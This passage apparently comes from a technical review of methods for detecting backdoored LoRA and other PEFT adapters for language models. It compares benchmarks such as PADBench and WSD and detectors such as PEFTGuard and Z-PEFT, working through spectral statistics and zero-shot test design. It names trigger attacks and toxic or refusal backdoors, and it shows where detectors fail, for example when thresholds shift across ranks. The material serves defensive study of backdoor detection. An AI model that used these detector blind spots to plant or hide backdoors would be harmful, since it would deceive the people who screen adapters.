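Sun and colleagues split the adapters in each standard condition into 80% for training and 20% for testing. They then held back a tenth of the training set for validation, to check the classifier during development without using the test adapters. A condition with 500 adapters thus has 360 for training, 40 for validation and 100 for testing. With half of the test adapters clean, one false alarm changes the measured false positive rate by two percentage points.

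This split suits an in-domain test, because the test adapters come from the same condition as the training adapters. A test of zero-shot transfer has to hold out whole conditions. The builder should also assign each shared clean adapter to either training or testing and keep that assignment for every attack. Otherwise the same adapter could be in the training set for one attack and the test set for another.

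### How PADBench adds up to 13,300

PADBench's main table has 36 rows, one for each condition. Grouped by what they vary, they come to:

| Group | Conditions | Clean | Backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, SQuAD and toxic-backdoors-alpaca | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Llama-2-7B, IMDB, four attacks | 4 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Llama-2-7B, AG News, four attacks | 4 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Llama-2-7B, toxic-backdoors-hard, default LoRA | 1 | 250 | 250 |
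| The same with other target matrices | 5 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| The same with other PEFT methods | 4 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The same at eight other ranks | 8 | 400 | 400 |
| Six other language models | 6 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Two models that process images | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 36 | 5,900 | 7,400 |

The rows list 13,300 distinct adapters. Every row has equal numbers of clean and backdoored adapters, and the rows add up to 14,800, or 7,400 of each. However, the four IMDB rows share one set of 250 clean adapters, and the four AG News rows share another. Each set is therefore counted three extra times, which adds 1,500 to the sum. The eight additional ranks have only 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters each.

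Some details of the collection are uncertain. Sun and colleagues write that the adapters with other target matrices come from toxic-backdoors-alpaca, but list them under toxic-backdoors-hard in their table. The table also lists the RoBERTa adapters at rank 256, whereas Pitzalis and colleagues, who worked with the released files, report rank 16. At rank 512, accuracies in both papers match fractions of 99 adapters (98/99 and 97/99) better than fractions of 100, so one file may be missing. These uncertainties don't change the overall description of PADBench, but anyone who uses it should count the files and read the ranks from the matrix shapes.

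### What the grid leaves empty

PADBench's text conditions include seven base models, five PEFT methods, nine ranks and eleven pairings of dataset and attack. Combining all of these would give 3,465 conditions, even with the target matrices fixed at query and value. PADBench covers 29 of them. Covering the rest with the usual number of adapters per condition would bring the total to more than 860,000 backdoored adapters. Gaps are therefore unavoidable, but they limit which questions researchers can use the benchmark to answer.

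In PADBench, rank varies independently of other factors only among the LoRA adapters trained on toxic-backdoors-hard for Llama-2-7B. This set covers one trigger and one kind of malicious output, so PADBench can't show whether a detector that works on new ranks there would work as well on, for example, a biblical-style trigger in news items. All four attacks appear on IMDB and AG News, but only in rank-256 LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B.

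The comparison of PEFT methods also confounds method with rank. The main LoRA group and the QLoRA and DoRA adapters have rank 256, while the LoRA+ and AdaLoRA adapters have rank 8. If a classifier trained on rank-256 LoRA adapters fails on AdaLoRA, either the method or the rank could be responsible. The 100 LoRA adapters at rank 8 provide a partial check, because a classifier that works on them does not fail on low-rank adapters in general.

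Each of the other language models has a single condition, which is toxic-backdoors-hard for five of them and IMDB with InsertSent for RoBERTa. Researchers therefore cannot train a detector on one attack against Llama-3-8B and test it on another. All of these base models date from 2024 or earlier, so a defender who wants to screen adapters for a current model has to train new adapters.

The grid also leaves out other important settings. PADBench's table has no column for the learning rate or the number of passes through the data, although the TrojAI evaluators found many detectors extremely sensitive to such settings. None of the adapters in the table changes the MLP layers, which process each word's representation after the attention block, but the adapters in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* change seven matrices in each of 28 layers, including the MLP ones. The released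 version of PADBench may be narrower still. Pitzalis and colleagues say that it provides only query and value weights, which would rule out most of the conditions with other target matrices.

### The WSD benchmark

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built a smaller benchmark with a different emphasis. It covers three base models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, and has the same composition for each:

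| Set | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 400 | 100 |
| Test | 50 | 50 |

The calibration set is split randomly into 80% for training and 20% for validation. Half of the poisoned adapters use the rare word "cf" as their trigger, and the other half use the phrase "Important update:". Each trigger has three poisoning rates, with about 17 calibration adapters and 8 test adapters for every combination. The three base models together have 1,800 adapters.

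The main strength of this benchmark is the variety of its clean adapters, because a detector for a public hub must accept harmless adapters of every kind. The calibration set has 400 clean adapters, 50 for each of eight tasks, which include general instruction following, school mathematics, question answering, programming and sentiment classification. In a single PADBench condition, all the clean adapters have learned the same task, so users who want a similar mixture have to combine conditions.

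The clean test adapters come from only four of the eight tasks. The paper's abstract says the test covers code and classification, but its breakdown of the test set includes neither. All four test tasks also appear in the calibration set, so the benchmark does not measure false alarms on an unfamiliar task. The test adapters do use separate random seeds, which should prevent exact duplicates.

The comparison between clean and poisoned adapters is less controlled than in PADBench. The paper breaks down the clean adapters by task but the poisoned ones only by trigger and poisoning rate, so a reader can't check whether both groups have the same mixture of tasks. If they don't, a classifier could partly be detecting the task. The paper also doesn't report clean accuracy or ASR. This omission matters most at the 1% poisoning rate, where some of the backdoors may not work.

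WSD also requires the updates to all four attention projections as input, but only one of PADBench's 36 conditions has adapters that change all four. Running WSD on the other 35 requires altering the detector, so the results will not test exactly the method that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues proposed.

### Smaller and newer collections

A gated collection on the Hugging Face Hub takes nearly the opposite approach to PADBench. Its creators trained adapters for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 in three categories: clean, toxic and refusal, where a refusal backdoor makes the model decline to answer. For each model and category, they used three choices of target matrices (query and value, MLP, or all) and four ranks from 64 to 512, and trained five adapters per combination. That makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 360 adapters, of which 120 are clean. Users must share their contact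 details to access the files.

This grid covers every combination of its chosen settings, so a researcher can vary the rank alone for either base model and either type of backdoor, and can also test adapters that change the MLP layers. But five adapters per combination are too few to train a separate classifier for each combination. The five runs also appear to differ only in training randomness, and the toxic adapters use toxic-backdoors-hard, so they repeat an attack that PADBench already covers at length. The collection would be more useful for testing a detector trained on a larger set.

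Other public collections are smaller. The Hub lists 32 models linked to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. BackdoorLLM, a project that compares attacks on language models, has published 25 models there, mostly one for each combination of attack, task and base model. The small language-model round of NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, described in the previous section, also includes Llama 2 models trained with LoRA.

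Newer work has added attacks but not many adapters. *LoRA-Patch* (2026), which proposes a repair method for backdoored adapters, compares one clean adapter for Llama-3.1-8B with five backdoored ones, each made with a different attack. Most of these attacks are absent from PADBench. One of them, virtual prompt injection, makes the model behave as if the user had added an instruction that is not in the prompt. One clean adapter is too few to estimate the false positive rate usefully, so a weight classifier would need many more for the same base model. PADBench has 250 clean adapters for Llama-3-8B but none for Llama-3.1-8B.

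## Turning adapter weights into a classifier's input

A weight classifier needs every adapter in the same format, with each input position meaning the same thing for every adapter. Adapter files don't meet this requirement because their matrices change shape with the rank, and two files with different numbers can make identical changes to the base model. PEFTGuard, WSD and Z-PEFT all avoid both problems by using the update ΔW = BA, but they keep very different amounts of it. For a Llama-2-7B adapter, PEFTGuard's classifier receives about a billion numbers, Z-PEFT's receives 49,152, and WSD's receives 20, as it does for any base model.

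### Why the product and not the factors

Suppose a rank-1 adapter has the column B = (3, 4) and the row A = (5, 12). Their product is a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (15, 36) and (20, 48). Doubling B to (6, 8) and halving A to (2.5, 6) gives the same product. The two adapters behave identically, but a classifier that takes the factors as input receives different numbers.

Higher ranks allow many more such changes. As Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, point out, any invertible r × r matrix R gives

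(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA.

R can reorder the columns of B and the rows of A, but it can also stretch, rotate or mix the columns. *W2T* (2026) contrasts this continuous range of equivalent adapters with the neuron reorderings that most earlier work on classifying weights had to handle. Sorting the weights, which helped Huster and colleagues with reordered neurons, would not help here because stretching and mixing change the values themselves. LoRA training also starts from random values, so two runs on the same data usually end with different factors even if their updates are similar.

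Multiplying B by A removes the ambiguity and gives a matrix whose shape doesn't depend on the adapter's rank. For a 4096 by 4096 weight matrix, B and A each have 32,768 entries at rank 8 and 1,048,576 at rank 256, but their product is always 4096 by 4096.

The product's disadvantage is its size, and Putterman and colleagues compare several ways around it. The one that needs the least computation is to keep only the product's singular values. These don't depend on the choice of R, but they also stay the same when the sign of B is reversed, which reverses the whole update and can ruin the fine-tuned model. They also carry no information about which inputs the adapter reacts to or what it makes the model write. This loss could help with detecting unfamiliar backdoors. Pitzalis and colleagues argue that it is harder for a classifier restricted to singular values to learn patterns specific to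 one attack or trigger.

PEFTGuard uses the full product of B and A, while WSD and Z-PEFT rely mainly on singular values. A third option, between these two, is to shrink the long sides of B and A to about 32 entries with learned matrices before multiplying them. The product is then only 32 by 32 but still contains some information about directions. Putterman and colleagues used this method for problems such as predicting a fine-tuned model's accuracy.

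### PEFTGuard and the full update

PEFTGuard computes ΔW for the query and value projections in every layer and stacks the results like the colour channels of an image. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so the stack has 64 channels of 4096 by 4096 entries, or 1,073,741,824 numbers. This size doesn't depend on the adapter's rank, so a rank-16 adapter, with about 8.4 million parameters, expands 128-fold.

Each unit in a fully connected layer would need a separate weight for every one of these numbers, which is more than a billion weights. Sun and colleagues therefore begin with a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters across the whole stack and produces a much smaller output. Fully connected layers then turn this output into a label. A convolution is not an obvious choice, because neighbouring entries of a weight matrix are not related in the way that neighbouring pixels are. However,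 all adapters for one base model share its neuron order, so a given position has the same meaning in each.

The researchers trained a separate classifier for each condition in PADBench, tested it on new adapters from that condition, and averaged the results of three training runs. The rows below cover 28 conditions.

| Conditions | Number | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, default LoRA, all text datasets and attacks | 11 | 98.3–100% | 0.984–1.000 |
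| Other language models | 6 | 98.3–100% | 1.000 |
| Other PEFT methods | 4 | 98.0–100% | 1.000 |
| Other target matrices | 5 | 100% | 1.000 |
| Models that process images | 2 | 99.3–99.7% | 1.000 |

With about 100 test adapters per condition, 98% accuracy means two errors. One of the perfect scores was on AdaLoRA adapters, whose backdoors worked on only 11.2% of triggered inputs. The classifier can therefore recognise an adapter trained on poisoned data even when the backdoor hardly works.

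The gap between the older detectors and PEFTGuard is smaller in AUROC than in the accuracies given earlier. On the RoBERTa sentiment adapters, Sun and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.500 for Trojan-Miner, which generates possible triggers, 0.606 for AttenTD, which looks for abnormal attention patterns, and 0.890 for PICCOLO, which reconstructs likely trigger words. MNTD, which uses the model's responses to queries, scored 0.937, so it ranked the adapters quite well even though its accuracy was only 88%. PEFTGuard scored 1.000. On the instruction-following adapters, MNTD fell to 0.510, close to chance, while PEFTGuard again scored 1.000.

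The researchers also tested whether a simpler way of shrinking the input would work as well as convolution. On AG News adapters, the original network had an accuracy of 98.3% and an AUROC of 0.996. Replacing the convolutional layer with average pooling, which reduces each block of entries to its mean, lowered accuracy to exactly 50% in all three runs and AUROC to 0.742. The classifier had presumably given every adapter the same label. Max pooling, which keeps the largest entry of each block, had an accuracy of 89.3% and an AUROC of 0.903. A likely explanation is that positive and negative changes cancel out in an average, while the maximum preserves unusually large entries. Two networks with more convolutional layers scored 96.3% and 98.0%, so the exact architecture seems to matter less than keeping the fine detail.

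On toxic-backdoors-hard, 100 training adapters were enough for the classifier to reach an AUROC of 0.995, even though it has a billion inputs. The clean and backdoored adapters in that condition must therefore differ in some large and consistent way. The condition is useful for checking that a detector works at all, but poor for comparing strong detectors.

### Statistics that describe a spectrum

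WSD and Z-PEFT replace each update matrix with a short description of its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ. This list is the spectrum of the update, and each value is the strength of one direction. The simplest statistics measure the size of the update. They include σ₁ itself and the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The following statistics describe the shape of the spectrum:

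- Concentration is the largest singular value divided by the sum of them all, σ₁ / Σσᵢ. It is 1 if the update has only one direction.
- Spectral entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ is each direction's share of the total. It is low when one direction dominates and high when the shares are equal.
- Effective rank is e raised to the power of the entropy. It converts the entropy into an approximate number of directions.
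- Stable rank is Σσᵢ² / σ₁². It also estimates the number of directions, but squaring gives the strongest one more influence.
- Excess kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is high when a few values lie far from the rest.

For example, two rank-3 updates might have singular values (8, 1, 1) and (4, 3, 3), which both add up to 10. The first update's values are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 of that total, so its entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.64. Its stable rank is (64 + 1 + 1)/64, or 1.03.

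| Statistic | (8, 1, 1) | (4, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Spectral entropy | 0.64 | 1.09 |
| Effective rank | 1.89 | 2.97 |
| Stable rank | 1.03 | 2.13 |

The first update acts almost entirely in one direction. The second uses all three directions nearly equally, and its effective rank is close to 3. Excess kurtosis can't distinguish these two examples, because each has one value above two equal ones, which always gives −1.5. It becomes useful with longer spectra. For example, it is about 4.1 for a spectrum with one 8 and eight 1s.

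Doubling every singular value doubles the Frobenius norm but leaves all five shape statistics unchanged. Changing the rank does affect them. If all directions are equally strong, raising the rank from 8 to 256 lowers concentration from 1/8 to 1/256 and raises entropy from 2.08 to 5.55. A classifier trained on adapters of only one rank may therefore receive values outside its training range when the rank changes.

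### Finding the singular values without the large matrix

Calculating all the singular values of a 4096 by 4096 matrix is slow, and a detector that did so for every layer and projection would lose much of its speed advantage. WSD and Z-PEFT avoid this by working with the two thin matrices whose product is the update. They use QR decomposition, which writes a matrix as a product QR. The columns of Q are orthonormal (they have length 1 and are at right angles to each other), and R is a small matrix that holds the remaining information.

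First decompose B and the transpose of A:

B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂.

Then substitute these into the update:

BA = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ.

Multiplying by a matrix with orthonormal columns doesn't change the length of a vector, so Q₁ and Q₂ affect the directions of the update but not their strengths. The nonzero singular values of BA are therefore the same as those of the core matrix R₁R₂ᵀ, which is only r × r.

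In the rank-1 example, B = (3, 4) has length 5 and A = (5, 12) has length 13. The core matrix is the single number 5 × 13 = 65, which is also the only nonzero singular value of the 2 × 2 product. The equivalent pair, (6, 8) and (2.5, 6), also gives 10 × 6.5 = 65.

For a rank-16 adapter, the core matrix has 256 entries instead of 16,777,216. The reduction shrinks as the rank rises. At rank 2048, the highest in PADBench, the core has about 4.2 million entries.

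### WSD and its 20 numbers

WSD examines only the 21st layer. For each of the four attention projections there, it calculates the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the concentration, the spectral entropy and a kurtosis. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calculate this kurtosis from the individual entries of ΔW, not from the singular values as in the definition above. A high kurtosis means that a few entries are much larger than the rest. Kurtosis is the only one of the five statistics that requires the program to construct the full matrix.

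Five statistics for each of four projections give 20 numbers. The researchers standardise each number using its mean and standard deviation in the training set, then fit a logistic regression. If every poisoned validation adapter scores higher than every clean one, they set the threshold a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest poisoned score. With scores of 0.2 and 0.8, for example, the threshold is 0.35. This favours catching poisoned adapters over avoiding false alarms. If the scores overlap, the researchers choose the threshold that maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

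They trained a separate detector for each of their three base models, and all three labelled every test adapter correctly.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues chose the layer by comparing layers and ranks. They scored each setting with an index that combined four measures of how easy it was to separate the two groups. A score of 0 would mean the worst result among the tested settings on every measure, and 1 the best. Late layers were clearly better. At rank 16, the index was 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. Changing the rank at layer 21 made less difference than changing the layer, with an index of 0.61 at rank 8, 0.79 at rank 16 and 0.75 at rank 32. Because the index only compares the tested settings with each other, a low value doesn't mean that detection was impossible.

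The paper describes its adapters as LoRA "applied at layer 21", which may mean that training changed no other layer. If so, WSD's input included the whole update. Most real adapters change many layers, and an attacker's changes could be in layers other than 21.

WSD did much worse when Pitzalis and colleagues ran it on PADBench's AG News adapters. Even with training and test adapters from the same condition, its AUROC was 0.45 for RIPPLES, 0.41 for the syntactic attack and 0.64 for StyleBkd. The detector they ran was slightly different. PADBench has no key or output updates for these adapters, and Pitzalis and colleagues probably used an earlier version of WSD, since they describe it as combining the projections into five statistics in total. These changes may have removed the useful information. The perfect scores on WSD's own benchmark may also have come partly from differences between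 its clean and poisoned adapters that are unrelated to backdoors. In either case, poor scores for WSD on unfamiliar PADBench attacks can't be attributed to the change of attack alone.

### Z-PEFT and the attention heads

Z-PEFT also uses logistic regression on spectral statistics, but it covers every layer and divides each projection by attention head. Each layer of Llama-2-7B has 32 heads, which process the text in parallel, and each head uses 128 of the 4096 rows of the query and value matrices. To get one head's share of an update, Pitzalis and colleagues multiply the matching 128 rows of B by A.

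They make this division because a backdoor might change only a few heads, and a statistic for the whole projection could hide this. They treat the query and value updates separately and, where the shapes match, also add them to form a third update. Placing the two B matrices side by side and stacking the two A matrices writes this sum as a product of two thin matrices, so the QR method works for it too.

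Each spectrum becomes 16 numbers. Eight are the largest singular values, with zeros added if there are fewer than eight. The other eight are the five shape statistics, the sum of the singular values, the sum of their squares and the Frobenius norm. With 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and three updates per head, this makes 32 × 32 × 3 × 16 = 49,152 numbers per adapter.

Many of these numbers overlap. For instance, the sum of squares is the Frobenius norm squared, and the effective rank can be computed from the entropy. The repetition can still help, since logistic regression only adds up weighted inputs and cannot square them or take their exponentials. But having far more inputs than training adapters makes overfitting easy. The researchers therefore penalise large coefficients and choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, repeatedly holding back part of the training set and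 testing on it.

Z-PEFT's main in-domain test was harder than PEFTGuard's in that a single detector had to handle 23 kinds of Llama-2-7B adapter, covering different datasets, attacks, PEFT methods and ranks. Pitzalis and colleagues trained the detector on all 23 kinds and tested it on new adapters of the same kinds. Its overall accuracy was 97.9% and its overall AUROC was 0.9986, with the lowest AUROC for any one kind being 0.981, for StyleBkd on IMDB. Separate detectors for four other base models had AUROCs between 0.991 and 1.000.

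The accuracy is somewhat inflated because the researchers set the threshold using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test set. If there were 50, they flagged the 50 with the highest scores. A defender would not know this number, so AUROC is better for comparing detectors.

When Pitzalis and colleagues trained and tested both detectors on the same AG News attack, one attack at a time, Z-PEFT had AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000 and PEFTGuard 0.996 to 1.000. Discarding almost all of the update therefore hardly affects in-domain detection. Z-PEFT easily beats WSD on PADBench, but splitting the update by head may not be the reason, because the two also differ in how many layers and which statistics they use.

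### Memory and running time

The difference in input size affects whether the training set fits in memory. A rank-256 adapter for Llama-2-7B takes 4 GiB in PEFTGuard's format at standard 32-bit precision. Pitzalis and colleagues calculated that 850 training adapters would need about 3.3 TiB of memory, but their machines had about 120 GiB each. Z-PEFT's statistics for the same adapters fit in a 164 MiB file.

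The researchers timed all three detectors in an experiment that trained on some AG News attacks and tested on another.

| Stage | PEFTGuard | Z-PEFT | WSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 24 hours (stopped) | 30.7 minutes | 1.45 minutes |
| Testing | 1.22 hours | 13.6 minutes | 0.67 minutes |

Calculating the statistics took 26.8 of Z-PEFT's 30.7 training minutes. In testing, the classification took about a second. Z-PEFT processes 3,072 small updates per adapter, which is largely why it is slower than WSD. If the 26.8 minutes cover the 850 training adapters, each took about two seconds. At that rate, screening 100,000 adapters of this size on one machine would take a little over two days.

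Pitzalis and colleagues stopped training PEFTGuard at their 24-hour limit, after almost three passes through the training data, so its scores in that experiment might have improved with more time. Their comparison may also overstate the time and memory it needs. They list processor cores and memory but no graphics processor, the usual hardware for a convolutional network. PEFTGuard also doesn't need all its training data in memory at once. Sun and colleagues trained it on four adapters at a time, which would take 16 GiB, but this requires loading or recalculating the large matrices on every pass.

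These times exclude training the labelled adapters, which for a new base model could easily take more time than the difference between half an hour and a day.

### Do backdoors concentrate the spectrum?

If backdoors concentrate the update in a few strong directions, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect, backdoored adapters should have higher concentration and lower entropy than clean ones. The researchers report this pattern in their poisoned adapters. They also measured how well each statistic alone separated their calibration adapters, averaging the AUROC over the four projections.

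| Statistic | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Concentration | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Spectral entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis of the entries | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Shape was more informative than size for all three base models, consistent with the hypothesis. However, the best single statistic was kurtosis for Llama, entropy for Gemma and, by a negligible margin, concentration for Qwen. The trained detectors also gave the most weight to different projections: value for Qwen, query and value for Gemma, and query, output and key for Llama.

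These scores can't confirm that backdoors make a spectrum more concentrated. Whenever an AUROC was below 0.5, the researchers subtracted it from 1, because a statistic can be higher in poisoned adapters for one model and lower for another. The score therefore doesn't show which way the statistic differed. This is reasonable for finding useful inputs, but the hypothesis predicts that poisoned adapters have more concentrated spectra. If the sign of the difference depends on the base model, the simple account of one dominant backdoor direction is at best incomplete.

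*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* provides further evidence that the best statistic depends on the model. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the average entropy of the MLP updates separated clean and poisoned adapters with an AUROC of 0.917. On the 7B version, the AUROC was only 0.658, although the poisoned adapters had lower entropy, as predicted. The AUROC for the participation ratio, another estimate of how many directions matter, fell from 0.775 to 0.579. Statistics that measure only the size of the updates also did worse on the 7B model, though some had separated the adapters perfectly or almost perfectly on the smaller one. These figures are rough because the experiment had only four clean adapters for each model.

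Z-PEFT's results show similar variation between attacks. Pitzalis and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides a classifier's score among its inputs. In logistic regression, each input's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average. The classifier labels an adapter backdoored if the total is positive and clean if it is negative. Concentration, kurtosis, entropy and the two rank estimates accounted for most of the scores, while the norms and individual singular values generally contributed less. Concentration and kurtosis contributed most for RIPPLES, while stable rank contributed most for the AdaLoRA adapters, adding 4.84 to the score of one correctly flagged adapter.

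The useful information was spread widely across the network. The value projection contributed the most overall, but no layer or head consistently dominated. Pitzalis and colleagues grouped the inputs by combination of layer, head, projection and statistic, and found that the top 10% of groups accounted for about 55% of the total contribution. This spread is some reason to doubt that one layer is enough for adapters that change every layer. The importance of individual statistics is also hard to judge precisely. Entropy and effective rank, for example, carry nearly the same information, so the classifier can divide weight between them in many ways without changing its predictions much.

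The features' combined score clearly separated two rank-1024 adapters, at −15.55 for the clean one and 16.26 for the backdoored one. Entropy, stable rank and effective rank pushed the two scores strongly in opposite directions. For a backdoored QLoRA adapter, the effective rank and several singular values raised the score, but the entropy and norms lowered it. The total was −0.04, equivalent to a 49% probability of a backdoor, so the detector narrowly missed it.

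## Setting up a zero-shot test and reading its scores

PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT make few mistakes on new adapters produced in the same way as their training examples. A defender rarely knows how a stranger produced an adapter, so it is more useful to test zero-shot transfer, which is detection under a condition absent from the training set. Researchers can set up such a test in several ways, and the same detector can label 50% or 100% of the adapters correctly depending on the threshold they choose.

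### A formal definition

Pitzalis and colleagues treat each condition τ as a separate task with its own probability distribution P(τ). A draw from P(τ) is a pair (Δ, y), where Δ is an adapter and y is 1 if the adapter is backdoored and 0 if it is clean. The training adapters come from m known conditions, τ₁ to τₘ. The test is zero-shot if it includes a target condition τ* for which

τ* ∉ {τ₁, …, τₘ}.

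In a zero-shot test, the target may differ from the training conditions in its attack, base model, PEFT method, rank or task data, or in several of these at once. The test can be easy, such as a move from rank 256 to rank 512, or very hard, such as a move to a new base model, attack and task. The term "zero-shot" therefore means little unless the researchers say which factors they held out.

PADBench allows a test of each factor, but with some restrictions:

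| Held-out factor | Adapters available | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | LoRA at nine ranks | One base model, task and attack |
| PEFT method | Five methods on the same data | Rank also differs between some methods |
| Attack | Four attacks on AG News and on IMDB | Same attacker's output and poisoning rate within each dataset |
| Task | The same four attacks on AG News and IMDB | The attacker's output changes with the task |
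| Base model | Six language models with the same attack | Matrix shapes differ between some models |

A test of transfer between base models has to score a detector on adapters from a base model it wasn't trained on. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used a separate detector for each of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, so their experiments were three in-domain tests, although they present them as a check on whether the backdoor signature transfers across architectures. Their results suggest that the recipe works on all three models, but don't show whether a detector trained on Llama adapters would work on Gemma adapters.

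The distribution P(τ) covers both clean and backdoored adapters, and holding out some factors changes only one of the two groups. PADBench's four AG News attacks share their clean adapters, so holding out one attack tests the detector on a new kind of backdoored adapter but the same kind of clean adapter it saw in training. This can measure whether the detector catches a new attack, but not how many false alarms it would raise on clean adapters for a new task. Holding out a rank, task or PEFT method changes both groups.

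### Three test designs

The simplest design is to train on one condition and test on another. Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on rank-256 LoRA adapters and tested it on the eight other ranks and, separately, on the four other PEFT methods. They also trained a classifier on each AG News attack and tested it on the other three, which gives 12 ordered pairs. The order matters because a classifier trained on rare-word triggers may recognise style triggers even if the reverse is not true.

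This design makes a drop in performance easy to explain if only one factor changes. But it underuses the available data, since a defender with examples of four attacks would be unlikely to train on just one. Readers may also be tempted to look up the best training attack for each target. Defenders can't do this because, as Pitzalis and colleagues point out, they would need to know which kind of adapter they have received to choose the best specialised detector.

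A leave-one-out test is closer to practice. Researchers train the detector on every condition in a group except one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each condition. Pitzalis and colleagues did this with the four AG News attacks, the nine LoRA ranks and the five PEFT methods. The result estimates how well a detector trained on all the available conditions would perform on a new one from the same group.

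The difficulty of the test depends on what remains in the training set. A detector tested on rank 64 can interpolate between training examples at ranks 32 and 128, but one tested on rank 2048 must extrapolate, because the nearest training examples are at rank 1024. When LoRA is held out, the training set still contains QLoRA adapters, whose files have the same form. An average over all targets can hide a failure on the most unusual one, so the lowest score is often more informative.

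The amount of training data can also vary between targets. In PADBench, holding out rank 256, the largest group, leaves 800 adapters for training, while holding out any other rank leaves 1,200.

The third design uses a mixed training pool. Pitzalis and colleagues combined adapters from different datasets, attacks, PEFT methods and ranks, held out one configuration at a time, and trained a single detector on the rest. This design is the most realistic of the three because one detector must handle any adapter it is given, but its results are the hardest to interpret because the pool may contain configurations very similar to the held-out one.

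For example, when the target is RIPPLES on AG News, the pool also contains RIPPLES adapters for IMDB, with the same five rare words as triggers. Unless the researchers removed those too, the attack was already in the training set and only its pairing with AG News was new. The same problem affects their test on rank-256 LoRA adapters from toxic-backdoors-hard, since the pool includes QLoRA and DoRA adapters with the same rank and attack. Both tests satisfy the formal definition, but neither shows that the detector can handle an attack or a rank absent from its training set.

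### Choosing settings without the target

Researchers also have to choose the detector's settings without looking at the target's scores. For Z-PEFT, Pitzalis and colleagues tried 12 combinations of penalty strength and class weighting, and picked the one with the best average AUROC in cross-validation on the training set. But if the cross-validation splits adapters at random, each held-back group contains the same conditions as the rest, so the procedure favours settings that work well in-domain. Holding back whole conditions would better simulate zero-shot transfer.

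When Sun and colleagues went from training on one attack to training on three, they also changed their training method. They added contrastive learning, which trains the network to represent adapters with the same label similarly and those with different labels differently. They also averaged the parameters of three classifiers trained on the same data. We therefore can't attribute the improvement over their single-attack test to the extra attacks alone.

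To separate these effects, they compared versions with different numbers of attacks and classifiers, with and without contrastive learning, using the syntactic attack as the target. The comparison is useful for understanding the method, but if they chose the final version from these scores, the syntactic attack was no longer fully unseen.

### How a perfect ranking can give 50% accuracy

Suppose a detector gives clean adapters scores between 0.02 and 0.10 and backdoored ones scores between 0.20 and 0.40. The AUROC is 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 the detector misses every backdoor, and its accuracy on a balanced test set is 50%. A threshold of 0.15 would label every adapter correctly.

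PEFTGuard has a milder version of this problem. In some transfers between AG News attacks, its accuracy was exactly 50% even though its AUROC was as high as 0.849. The classifier had presumably given every adapter the same label, but accuracy doesn't show which one. Researchers should report the true and false positive rates separately to distinguish a detector that is useless because it flags nothing from one that would shut down a repository by flagging everything.

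An experiment in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* shows how changing the rank can cause this failure. The detector measures the size of the update to each of 196 weight matrices, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and uses the standard deviation of these sizes as its score. The threshold was the highest clean score at rank 16, 1.052 × 10⁻⁴. The table gives the scores in units of 10⁻⁴.

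| Rank | Clean scores | Poisoned scores | AUROC | Flagged at the rank-16 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.775–0.813 | 0.829–0.855 | 1.000 | No adapters |
| 16 | 1.024–1.052 | 1.062–1.119 | 1.000 | All poisoned, no clean |
| 32 | 1.255–1.281 | 1.304–1.343 | 1.000 | All adapters |

The statistic separates clean from poisoned adapters at every rank, but its values rise with rank in both groups. A threshold from rank 16 is therefore too high for rank 8 and too low for rank 32. Each of the two new ranks has only three clean and three poisoned adapters. Even if the statistic were pure noise, all three poisoned adapters would score above all three clean ones 5% of the time at a given rank. The shift in scale is much clearer, because the ranges for different ranks are far apart.

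Computing a separate AUROC for each rank hides this shift. Pooling all 46 adapters gives 360 pairs of a poisoned and a clean adapter, and the poisoned one scores higher in 249 of them, so the pooled AUROC is only 0.69. This figure is more relevant to a defender who wants one threshold for adapters of every rank. Z-PEFT's pooled in-domain AUROC of 0.9986 is impressive because it requires scores for 23 kinds of adapter to be on roughly the same scale.

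A defender can read the rank from the adapter file and set a threshold for that rank, as *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* recommends. This requires training some clean adapters at the new rank but no backdoored ones. It is a sensible compromise, although the test is no longer strictly zero-shot. It doesn't help when the attack differs, because the file doesn't reveal which attack was used.

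### How researchers set their thresholds

PEFTGuard outputs a label directly. Sun and colleagues describe no separate step for choosing a threshold, so the classifier probably picks whichever class has the higher score, equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. This rule does not adjust for a shift in the scores.

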